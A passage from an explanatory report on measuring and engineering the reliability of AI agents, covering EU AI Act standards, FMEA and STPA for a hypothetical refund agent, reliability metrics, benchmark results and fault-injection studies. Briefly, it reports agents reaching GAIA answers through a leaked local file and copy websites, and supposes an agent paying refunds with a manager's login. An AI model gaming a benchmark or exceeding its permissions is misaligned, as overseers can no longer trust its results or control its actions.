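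The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Articles 9 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026. The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce them.

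A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This test is clear enough for a machine but harder to apply to a model that its provider retrains every month. A provider might also postpone a useful repair to avoid triggering the rules. For AI in regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can stop applying.

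### The technical standards

Engineers can't test a system against a phrase like "as resilient as possible", so the Act relies on technical standards to supply the detail. Europe's standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that the systems of providers who follow it meet whichever parts of Articles 9 to 15 it covers, as the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains.

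Of these standards, only EN 18286, on quality management, had reached that stage by the autumn of 2026. A draft failed to win enough approval in a public enquiry that ended in January, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard was adopted on 12 July and entered into force on 14 October.

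EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which covers how a provider organises and documents its work, so CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything" overstates its effect. Good procedures make it more likely that someone will notice a biased hiring tool before release, but they don't determine how much bias is too much.

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, matters more for the choice between prevention and mitigation. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a provider can reduce a risk by lowering either. The May 2026 draft contains a "hierarchy of risk control". In February, VDE gave the standard's order as inherently safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. The provider then verifies its measures, evaluates what remains of each risk, and finally evaluates the overall residual risk.

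The contents of the draft also place the criteria for acceptable risk before the risk analysis. This order makes it a little harder for a provider to find a problem and then choose criteria that make it acceptable, although the draft lets providers update their criteria. The text could still change, since the public enquiry in Germany closed only on 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute.

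The standard on accuracy and robustness, which would support much of Article 15, is further behind, and its number is unclear. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* titles prEN 18229-2 "Accuracy and robustness" and dates the draft to January 2027, but the abstract below the title describes a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview Luxembourg published in July, lists part 2 as "Transparency", between parts on logging and human oversight. The May draft of prEN 18228 still cites a single part covering all three subjects, so the committee has probably split that part and renumbered the series. The Luxembourg overview lists no published European standard on accuracy or robustness, but an international series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks.

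The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also address functional safety, which concerns whether a protective function such as an emergency brake works when needed. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify further methods that provide the missing assurance. Engineers know of no adequate methods for class III.

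Designers whose systems fall in class III still have an option that the report considers, which is to have a conventional safety function supervise the equipment the AI controls. For example, a neural network might plan a robot arm's movements while a simple light barrier cuts the power whenever a person comes too close. The planning can then be unreliable without endangering anyone, provided that the barrier works and that cutting the power leaves the arm in a safe state.

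The planned technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 could set requirements, whereas the technical report it would succeed can only provide information. Portail Qualité listed the specification as still under development in July 2026.

### Goals without thresholds

A natural criticism of all these texts is that they set goals but give no figures for when a system has met them. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The draft prEN 18228 requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". NIST leaves the "precise threshold values" to human judgement.

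Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants and another rejects 10% (invented figures). Both providers could declare their figures in the instructions and describe them as appropriate. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider also assesses for itself whether the system complies, and outside bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. The company selling the system therefore chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. An authority can object later, but it would have no official threshold to cite.

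The usual reply is that thresholds have to depend on the use. Missing 2% of the faces in a holiday album is a minor nuisance, but a driverless car that misses 2% of pedestrians is extremely dangerous. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announces a draft on testing and evaluation, starts by observing that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between fields. Legal thresholds also become outdated when the technology improves quickly. An error rate that was impressive in 2023 may be a sign of carelessness now, and a provider that meets the legal threshold has less reason to improve on it.

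This is a good argument against one threshold for all AI systems, but a weaker one against separate thresholds for separate uses, which other industries already have. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can set such a figure because everyone agrees on what a crash is and airlines count the hours. Setting a threshold for hiring systems is harder, because two competent recruiters may disagree about whether an applicant was qualified, and nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

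Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A provider can set an undemanding threshold but can't relax it after a bad result. Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would at least make the declared figures of competing tools comparable.

Until such benchmarks exist, each provider has to set its own figure. The maker of a hiring tool might decide that the tool may wrongly reject at most 3% of qualified applicants, both overall and in each legally protected group. To test this, the maker first has to decide who counts as qualified, which applicants and jobs the tool is for, and whether passing a doubtful application to a recruiter counts as a failure.

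## Stating the intended function, the operating limits and what counts as a failure

Pan and colleagues say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating limits, and evidence that applies within those limits. The hiring tool's 3% limit on wrong rejections is one such claim.

Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 requests a month. (This and all later figures about the shop are invented.) Calling the agent "99% reliable" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which requests are covered or what counts as a failure. A better claim would be that the version now in use pays the wrong amount in at most 1% of requests in English about orders from the past year. The shop would still have to specify whether refusing a valid request counts as paying the wrong amount.

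Pan and colleagues recommend writing all this down in a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy. Their worked example covers driverless cars that four companies tested in California, and its seven elements also fit the refund agent.

| Element | Driverless cars | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Drive on public roads under the state's rules for testers | Decide refund requests and pay those the shop's rules allow |
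| Operating limits | California, December 2017 to November 2019 | Requests in English, orders from the past year, refunds up to $100 |
| Definition of failure | The car leaves autonomous mode (crashes are a separate matter) | Wrong amount, disclosure of another customer's data, deletion of records, or any action without permission |
| Metrics | Exits from autonomous mode per mile, and their trend | Failures of each kind per request |
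| Test data | Reports that the companies had to file | 10,000 past requests that staff decided independently |
| Monitoring | Monthly exits compared with miles driven | Weekly check of a random sample |
| Limits of the evidence, and when to renew it | Ignores differences between individual cars | Too few requests to reveal very rare failures; retest after any change of model, instructions or tools |

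Failures under the California definition are easy to count, and the companies' reports contain 479 exits from autonomous mode. But as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the definition leaves out dangerous driving in which nobody took over. It presumably also includes cases where a cautious test driver took over when nothing was wrong.

Once the system changes, the shop can't keep quoting last year's figure, because the evidence for it came from the old system. Pan and colleagues recommend that the shop record any change to the model, its instructions, a tool or a workflow, and retest whatever the change affects. A new refund form may affect only how the agent reads amounts, but a new model could affect everything. This is a lot of work for a shop whose rented model is updated by its provider every few weeks. Keeping a fixed set of test requests to rerun after each update would reduce the work.

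### Failure modes and effects analysis

To define failure, the shop has to know how the agent could fail. Engineers have used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for this since the 1940s. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) describes the steps. A team lists the system's functions and the ways each could fail, called failure modes. For each mode, the team identifies the causes and the effects on the failed part and the whole system. It then scores the modes and proposes actions. In Pan and colleagues' version for AI, the team also lists the signs that would reveal each failure and the controls that would prevent or limit it.

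For the refund agent, a short table might cover three failure modes.

| Failure mode | Causes | Effects | Signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong refund amount (1% of requests, $30 each) | Wrong entry in the price table; misread receipt | The shop or the customer loses money | Refund doesn't match the order; complaints | A separate program recalculates the amount |
| B. Disclosure of another customer's data (0.01% of requests, $2,000 each) | A search by surname returns two customers' orders | Loss of privacy, possibly danger to the customer | A reply contains someone else's address | The agent can look up only the requester's orders |
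| C. Bulk deletion of order records (once in 5 million requests, $2 million each) | The agent has permission to delete and mistakes live records for a test copy | The shop can't process orders or refunds | A delete command; a sudden drop in the number of records | No permission to delete; backups |

At 100,000 requests a month, the shop can expect 1,000 wrong amounts and 10 disclosures every month, but only one bulk deletion in about four years. It could estimate the first two rates from its records, but bulk deletions are too rare for it to estimate the third well.

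*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) used four language models to look for more failure modes in the Radiation Planning Assistant, which outlines organs on scans and plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the system, and one earlier study listed 290 failure modes. The models generated 190, of which 79 were new, relevant and clear.

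The team's experts scored three of the new failure modes above the high-risk threshold, and all three concerned people's roles. Staff might assume that the software had already done the quality checks, they might assume that a colleague had done them, or nobody might be assigned to check the outlines. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but said their own procedures made them unlikely. The language models were much less useful for ranking risks, giving an average score of 110 compared with the experts' 36.

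Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used severity classes adapted from FMEA to sort problems in an early-stage auditing agent. They planted errors in synthetic documents and ran the agent 220 times. Their monitors couldn't distinguish the runs with planted errors from clean ones, because poor connections between the agent's stages hid everything else. A failure table that listed only wrong answers would have left out the agent's main problem. The sorting worked well for this agent, sending only about 2% of the findings to people. Most of the researchers work for the company Reins AI, and they tested a single system.

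FMEA depends on the team thinking of the possible failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. Neither team had listed missed doses, the most common kind of relevant incident (7 of 22). The teams also expected most failures to happen far more often than they were reported, but staff don't report every incident, so the teams' estimates may have been more accurate than they appeared.

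The work also takes time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 analyses and completed 8. Lack of time stopped 7 of the other 11.

### Multiplying the scores

Many teams score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and detection, where a high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. They multiply the three scores into a risk priority number and deal with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

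The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on checks in radiotherapy, reproduces a scale on which an occurrence score of 1 stands for a frequency of 0.01%. On this scale the refund agent's disclosures and deletions would both score 1, although disclosures are 500 times as frequent. With plausible invented values for the other scores, the shop might get these results:

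| Failure mode | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong amount | 7 | 3 | 5 | 105 |
| B. Disclosure | 1 | 7 | 8 | 56 |
| C. Bulk deletion | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

Deletion ranks last of the three, although its average cost per request is the highest. It gets a low detection score because staff would notice the missing records at once, but only after they were gone. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, define detection as the chance of diagnosing a failure before its effects appear. On that definition, deletion might score 10, which would raise its product to 100 and put it above disclosure. The ranking therefore depends on how the team defines detection, which it may never have discussed.

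The severity, occurrence and detection scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues argue that multiplying the scores is therefore invalid. Multiplication also makes the effect of a one-point change in one score depend on the other two. If occurrence and detection are both 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 to the product. If detection stays at 8 but occurrence is 3, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24.

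Very different failures can also get the same number. Quality Digest (2020) compares two failures, one scoring 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the other scoring 3, 8 and 10. Multiplying the scores gives 240 for both, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance. In *Utilizing process mining in quality management*, a hospital team assessing AI software that outlines organs gave the same number, 24, to wrong outlines, misread image artefacts and faulty connections with other software.

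A 2019 handbook for the car industry replaced the product of the three scores with a priority table that gives severity the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. The international standard IEC 60812 offers the alternative of adding the scores if the scales are logarithmic. If each extra point means ten times the frequency or ten times the harm, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Ciani and colleagues found that adding removes the gaps between possible values but produces more ties, with up to 75 combinations of scores sharing one total. They concluded that no simple formula solves every problem and that multiplying the scores is still suitable in many cases.

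That seems too generous when better figures exist. The shop has estimates of how often each failure occurs and what it costs, so converting them into ranks only discards information. Scores are more useful early on, when a team has no figures and needs to decide what to investigate, as long as someone looks at every severe failure regardless of its total score.

### Starting from the harm

FMEA usually starts with a part or function that fails, and Shefa and Topcu consider it poorly suited to failures caused by unforeseen interactions. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas, works backward from the harm.

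Suppose someone buys a jacket as a gift and the recipient asks the refund agent to take it back. The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts list the people affected and the losses they want to avoid, such as a loss of privacy. They then identify hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a loss. Here the hazard is that order details reach someone other than the buyer. Reversing it gives a constraint: the agent may send order details only to the buyer.
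2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, by which actions, and with what feedback. The agent controls the messages to customers, and the order service tells it what the order contains.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, check whether each action could cause harm if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or stopped too early. Confirming an order's details is unsafe if the person asking is not the buyer.
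4. They look for reasons why the unsafe action might happen. The order service supplies the buyer's home address with every order, and the agent's instructions tell it to confirm all details before it pays.

The order service, the agent and the email system all work as designed, but the recipient learns the buyer's address. An FMEA team might think of this case too, but a list of broken parts would not lead them to it.

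Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to a similar problem. In their example, an agent resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and emails colleagues the reason. Doshi and colleagues used this loss of privacy to derive a requirement that emails must not include private information without the user's permission. They turned it into a rule that a program outside the agent could enforce, so the agent couldn't ignore it.

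Doshi and colleagues then checked a formal model of the design. Without such rules, the checker quickly found ways for private data to leak. With them, it found no leaks in the sequences of steps it covered, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The guarantee applies only to the model, since they had not yet built the enforcement program. It also depends on correct labels, because the rule will let the appointment through if it is wrongly labeled "public".

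Hong and colleagues used a language model to help apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 groups with an interest in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. The automated search for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. It produced some useful ideas, such as the risk of sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. But one of the 50 hazards was the lack of a central dashboard, which is more a missing control than a dangerous condition. The study didn't measure whether the analysis made the app safer, and the number of hazards listed is little evidence that it did.

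*Who Analyses the Analyser (2026)* applies the same method, STPA, to a safety analysis tool that relies on a language model. The tool's hazards include unlogged calls to the model and reports released while its own checks still show errors.

STPA is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as harm, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out in *From Silos to Systems* that people disagree about many harms from AI. The paper applied STPA to a system that warns of infection in premature babies, an automated insulin system and image generators. It found that the basic steps carried over, but needed adapting to how opaque and autonomous each system was.

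The two methods work well together. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations (2020)* describes using both, with STPA used to find dangerous interactions between components. The *Safety* chapter suggests alternating between the two directions by starting with a wrong prediction, finding the hazard it creates, and then looking for other causes of that hazard.

### How the work goes wrong

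Excluding awkward cases from the operating limits is especially tempting after a test. Suppose the shop tests the agent on 10,000 requests and finds 190 wrong amounts, a rate of 1.9%, and 100 of them came from the 1,000 requests in foreign currencies. The shop can then declare foreign currencies outside the limits and report 90 errors in 9,000 requests, or 1%, without improving the agent.

Narrowing the limits is legitimate if the shop also makes the agent pass foreign currency requests to staff. The shop should then test the agent on new requests, because the agent may have done badly on a category in the first test partly by chance. If the agent keeps accepting foreign currencies, customers will still experience the 1.9% rate, regardless of the rate given in the reliability case.

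Teams also overlook process failures. All three modes in the shop's table are bad outcomes, so the table has no row for an agent that pays the right amount but uses a manager's login to do it. The reliability case counts actions without permission as failures, but nobody will measure them unless someone adds a row and a way to detect them. Boston and colleagues score how suitable an agent's process is separately from the quality of its result, which makes process failures harder to overlook.

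The people who bear the harm are often left out of the discussion. Dobbe wants those affected to have a say in identifying hazards, but Shebl and colleagues list doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratory staff and managers as the groups invited to join their hospital teams, and no patients. Hong and colleagues deliberately considered indirect groups such as local businesses, but using a language model to guess what a business values does not replace asking its owner.

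For the refund agent, the $2,000 cost of a disclosure might cover the shop's legal fees and compensation. A customer who has moved to escape a violent former partner would value the harm of disclosing her new address very differently. If the shop asked customers before setting its severity scores, it might decide that addresses need stricter protection than other order details.

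## Measuring how often and how badly a system fails

Once the shop has decided what counts as a failure, it can count failures. Developers usually report average accuracy, the share of test tasks that a system gets right. That average is the same whether the errors fall on a few tasks or on all of them, and whether each one costs $30 or $2 million, so the shop also needs other measures.

### Success in every run

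Many customers send the refund agent much the same request, so the shop wants to know how often the agent gets a request right every time. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, it succeeds in all of k runs with probability p^k. Averaging over T tasks gives the all-of-k success rate, which researchers write as pass^k:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ p_t^k

Three invented agents with the same average accuracy have very different all-of-eight rates.

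| Agent | Average accuracy | Success in all of 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

Suppose an agent attempts each task eight times, and the attempts are independent. If it has a 90% chance of success on every task, it will succeed on all eight attempts for 0.9^8, or about 43%, of tasks. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80% chance on the rest, its average success rate is still 90%, but the all-of-eight rate rises to (1 + 0.8^8)/2, or about 58%. For a given average, the rate of success on all k attempts is lowest when the agent has the same success rate on every task.

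A similar-looking measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of the k runs succeeds. The first agent would score almost 100% on it over eight runs. That suits a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works, but not the shop, because the agent pays refunds as it runs and the shop can't choose the best result afterward.

Testers have to estimate the true success rate, p, from a few runs. Raising the observed rate to the power k overestimates, on average, the chance of k successes in a row. If a task succeeded in four of five runs, for example, 0.8^3 suggests a 51% chance of three successes in a row. A better estimate is the share of all three-run sets from those five runs that contain no failures, which is four out of ten, or 40%.

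### Consistency, robustness and harm

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. They run each task several times and score it as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. With enough runs, the three agents in the table would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

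An earlier version of the paper used an incorrect formula for consistency. With five runs, it gave a negative number whenever the results differed, and the software changed that number to zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored 0, where it now scores 0.36. Four readers noticed the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard. The corrected score still tends to overstate consistency slightly when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2, because on some tasks four or all five runs will have the same result by luck.

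To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under injected faults by its accuracy without them, and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Weak agents can score well on this ratio. The least accurate agent on the dashboard gets only 16.7% of tasks right but has a perfect score for tolerating faults.

Two further measures concern the agent's stated confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its successes from its failures.

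The measure of harm multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are:

risk = P(violation) × mean severity of violations

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of tasks therefore has the same risk, 0.025, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5% of tasks, though most shops would prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare catastrophes, but multiplying frequency by severity has some of the same weakness. The weights also understate differences in harm, since the highest is only four times the lowest, while one bulk deletion costs the shop as much as about 67,000 wrong refunds. A shop that can estimate its costs should use them instead of the weights.

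### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The newest models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The other was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. The final version of the study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

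The researchers ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from word choice. The runs still differed because of rounding and server load.

For some tests, GPT-4o reworded the tasks to imitate the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. In the tests with altered formats, a tool might return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was in its answer, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for violations.

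Princeton's dashboard gives these scores, where 1 is best:

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest | Most accurate agent (80.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome in every run | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Similar cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Tolerance of tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
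| Tolerance of rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Consistency was modest throughout. All the agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order. An agent that varies the order of its actions is harder to audit, even when it reaches the right result, but the variation may also help it get around obstacles.

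The agents differed more in how well they handled rewording than in how well they handled tool faults, where 12 of the 15 scored at least 0.95. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when a customer reworded a request, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools leave only a few sensible courses of action, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search. If they are right, the refund agent should cope with rewording fairly well, since its choices are narrow too.

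Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, though every agent remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scored 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence barely indicated which tasks it had failed. That is a problem for a shop that wants to use an agent's confidence to decide which refunds to hold back.

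Most rule violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. However, the size of the gap depends partly on the scales. Reliability scores start high because even a poor agent gets credit for failing consistently. Between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents on the dashboard, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These gains close 70% of the distance to a perfect score for accuracy and 58% for reliability.

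Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They tested each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might give different results. The language model that judged violations can make mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

The benchmark also had leaks. Before the final version, agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on their own computer, and many went straight to websites that had copies. The researchers closed these routes and reran the tests. In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed no models newer than those in the paper, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the latest ones.

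### Faults that give no warning

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that some faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on a live system, so testers cause them deliberately. Netflix regularly did this in its own running systems, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied the same idea, known as chaos engineering, to AI agents.

The test by Rabanser and colleagues was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In their published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees the fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. Nine in ten faults were also obvious, such as timeouts, server errors and lost connections, and the rest involved incomplete, malformed or empty data.

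Agents handle bad data much worse than obvious faults. A timeout prompts an agent to try again, but a wrong price gives it no sign that anything is wrong. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent setups on 12 faults, running each setup ten times per fault. On average, the setups passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten runs when a tool malfunctioned, depending on the fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the data was bad.

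AgentChaos (2026), a testing tool by Gou Tan and colleagues, tampers with the language model's responses instead of the tools'. Its developers tried it on five agent systems with four language models, using 65 fault configurations. Every system performed worse, by up to 50 percentage points. Truncated and empty responses did more harm than the most severe faults because they passed unnoticed from one step to the next. They were also hard to trace afterwards, and diagnostic accuracy for truncation was only 4.3%.

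The systems ranked in much the same order of robustness whichever language model they used, which suggests that improving an agent's design may help more than using a better model. Another fault-injection study, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), is subtitled *Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*. But the model clearly matters too. In the *AgentCheck* tests, the DeepSeek setup passed 29 of 40 runs with bad data, while the Llama setup passed 13. AgentChaos also found that a well-designed agent loses its advantage when a fault persists.

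The most informative test for the refund agent would therefore be to give it a price table with some wrong or missing entries. Switching off the order service would be easier to run as a test, but the agent will probably pass it.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

Reliability also falls as tasks get longer. The research organisation METR measures this with tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do most of the tasks to establish how long each one takes. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

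p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

The 50% horizon is much longer than the 80% horizon. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. A manager who hears that the model can do two days' work may not realise that it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour.

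The 50% time horizon seems to have grown from about 5 times the 80% horizon to about 14 times, but the evidence is weak. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026 and regards the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a revised 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the benchmark has few very long tasks and that the best models can solve nearly all of its tasks.

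METR does not publish a 99% horizon. If GPT-5's curve held at that level, the horizon would be about half a minute, but measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Mistakes in the test would also matter more. If errors made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%.

A system with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks each had a 50% success rate, GPT-5 would succeed in all of six runs on 34% of tasks, compared with under 2% if every task had a 50% success rate.

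The curve may be too simple. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, so a small change in ability could move it by many minutes. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that lengthened every task by the same proportion would not change the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so the existence of a large gap is more certain than either figure.

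Measurement has become harder since then. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Performance at work may be much lower than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. Some of the difference may arise because Naam derived the estimates from the models' scores on a general capability index. But METR has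 also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### What a clean test proves about rare failures

A success rate of 80% or even 99% doesn't measure how often failures as rare as bulk deletion happen. The shop may run a long test, see no deletions and still be unsure what that shows about the risk.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

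p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test of 300 trials without a failure therefore puts the bound at 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

In the shop's table, bulk deletion happens once in 5 million requests. Showing that it is no more frequent than that would take 15 million trials without a deletion, which is twelve and a half years of requests at 100,000 a month. Disclosure of another customer's data happens once in 10,000 requests, and showing that it is no more frequent than that would take 30,000 trials without a disclosure. The shop's planned test on 10,000 past requests has a 37% chance of containing no disclosures, even though the agent would cause about ten a month in use.

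The rule is also hard for good agents to meet. An agent that fails once in 200 requests has half the failure rate the 1% limit allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be almost thirty times lower than the limit. The shop could instead plan a longer test that allows for some failures. With one failure in n trials, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 475 trials to support the same 1% claim.

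Repeating the same tasks lowers the upper bound on an agent's failure rate less than the number of runs suggests. An agent that commits no severe violation in five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks has 130 clean runs, which would give an upper bound of 3/130, or 2.3%. But if some kinds of task provoke violations and others don't, the test has sampled only 26 tasks, and the upper bound on the share of tasks that provoke violations is about 11%.

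A bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose gift returns made up six of the shop's 300 test requests, or 2%, and rise to 30% of all requests in January, with no change to the software. Six trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39%, so gift returns alone could push the overall failure rate to almost 12% without contradicting the test.

The old trials also stop counting once the agent changes, which is a particular problem for agents that retain what they learn from experience. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each such update as a repair that creates a new version, which has to qualify again. If the agent updates itself every night, the shop can never collect 15 million trials of one version. The shop could reuse some of the old evidence if it could show that an update did not change the relevant behaviour, but that is hard to show for a neural network.

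### Accelerated testing

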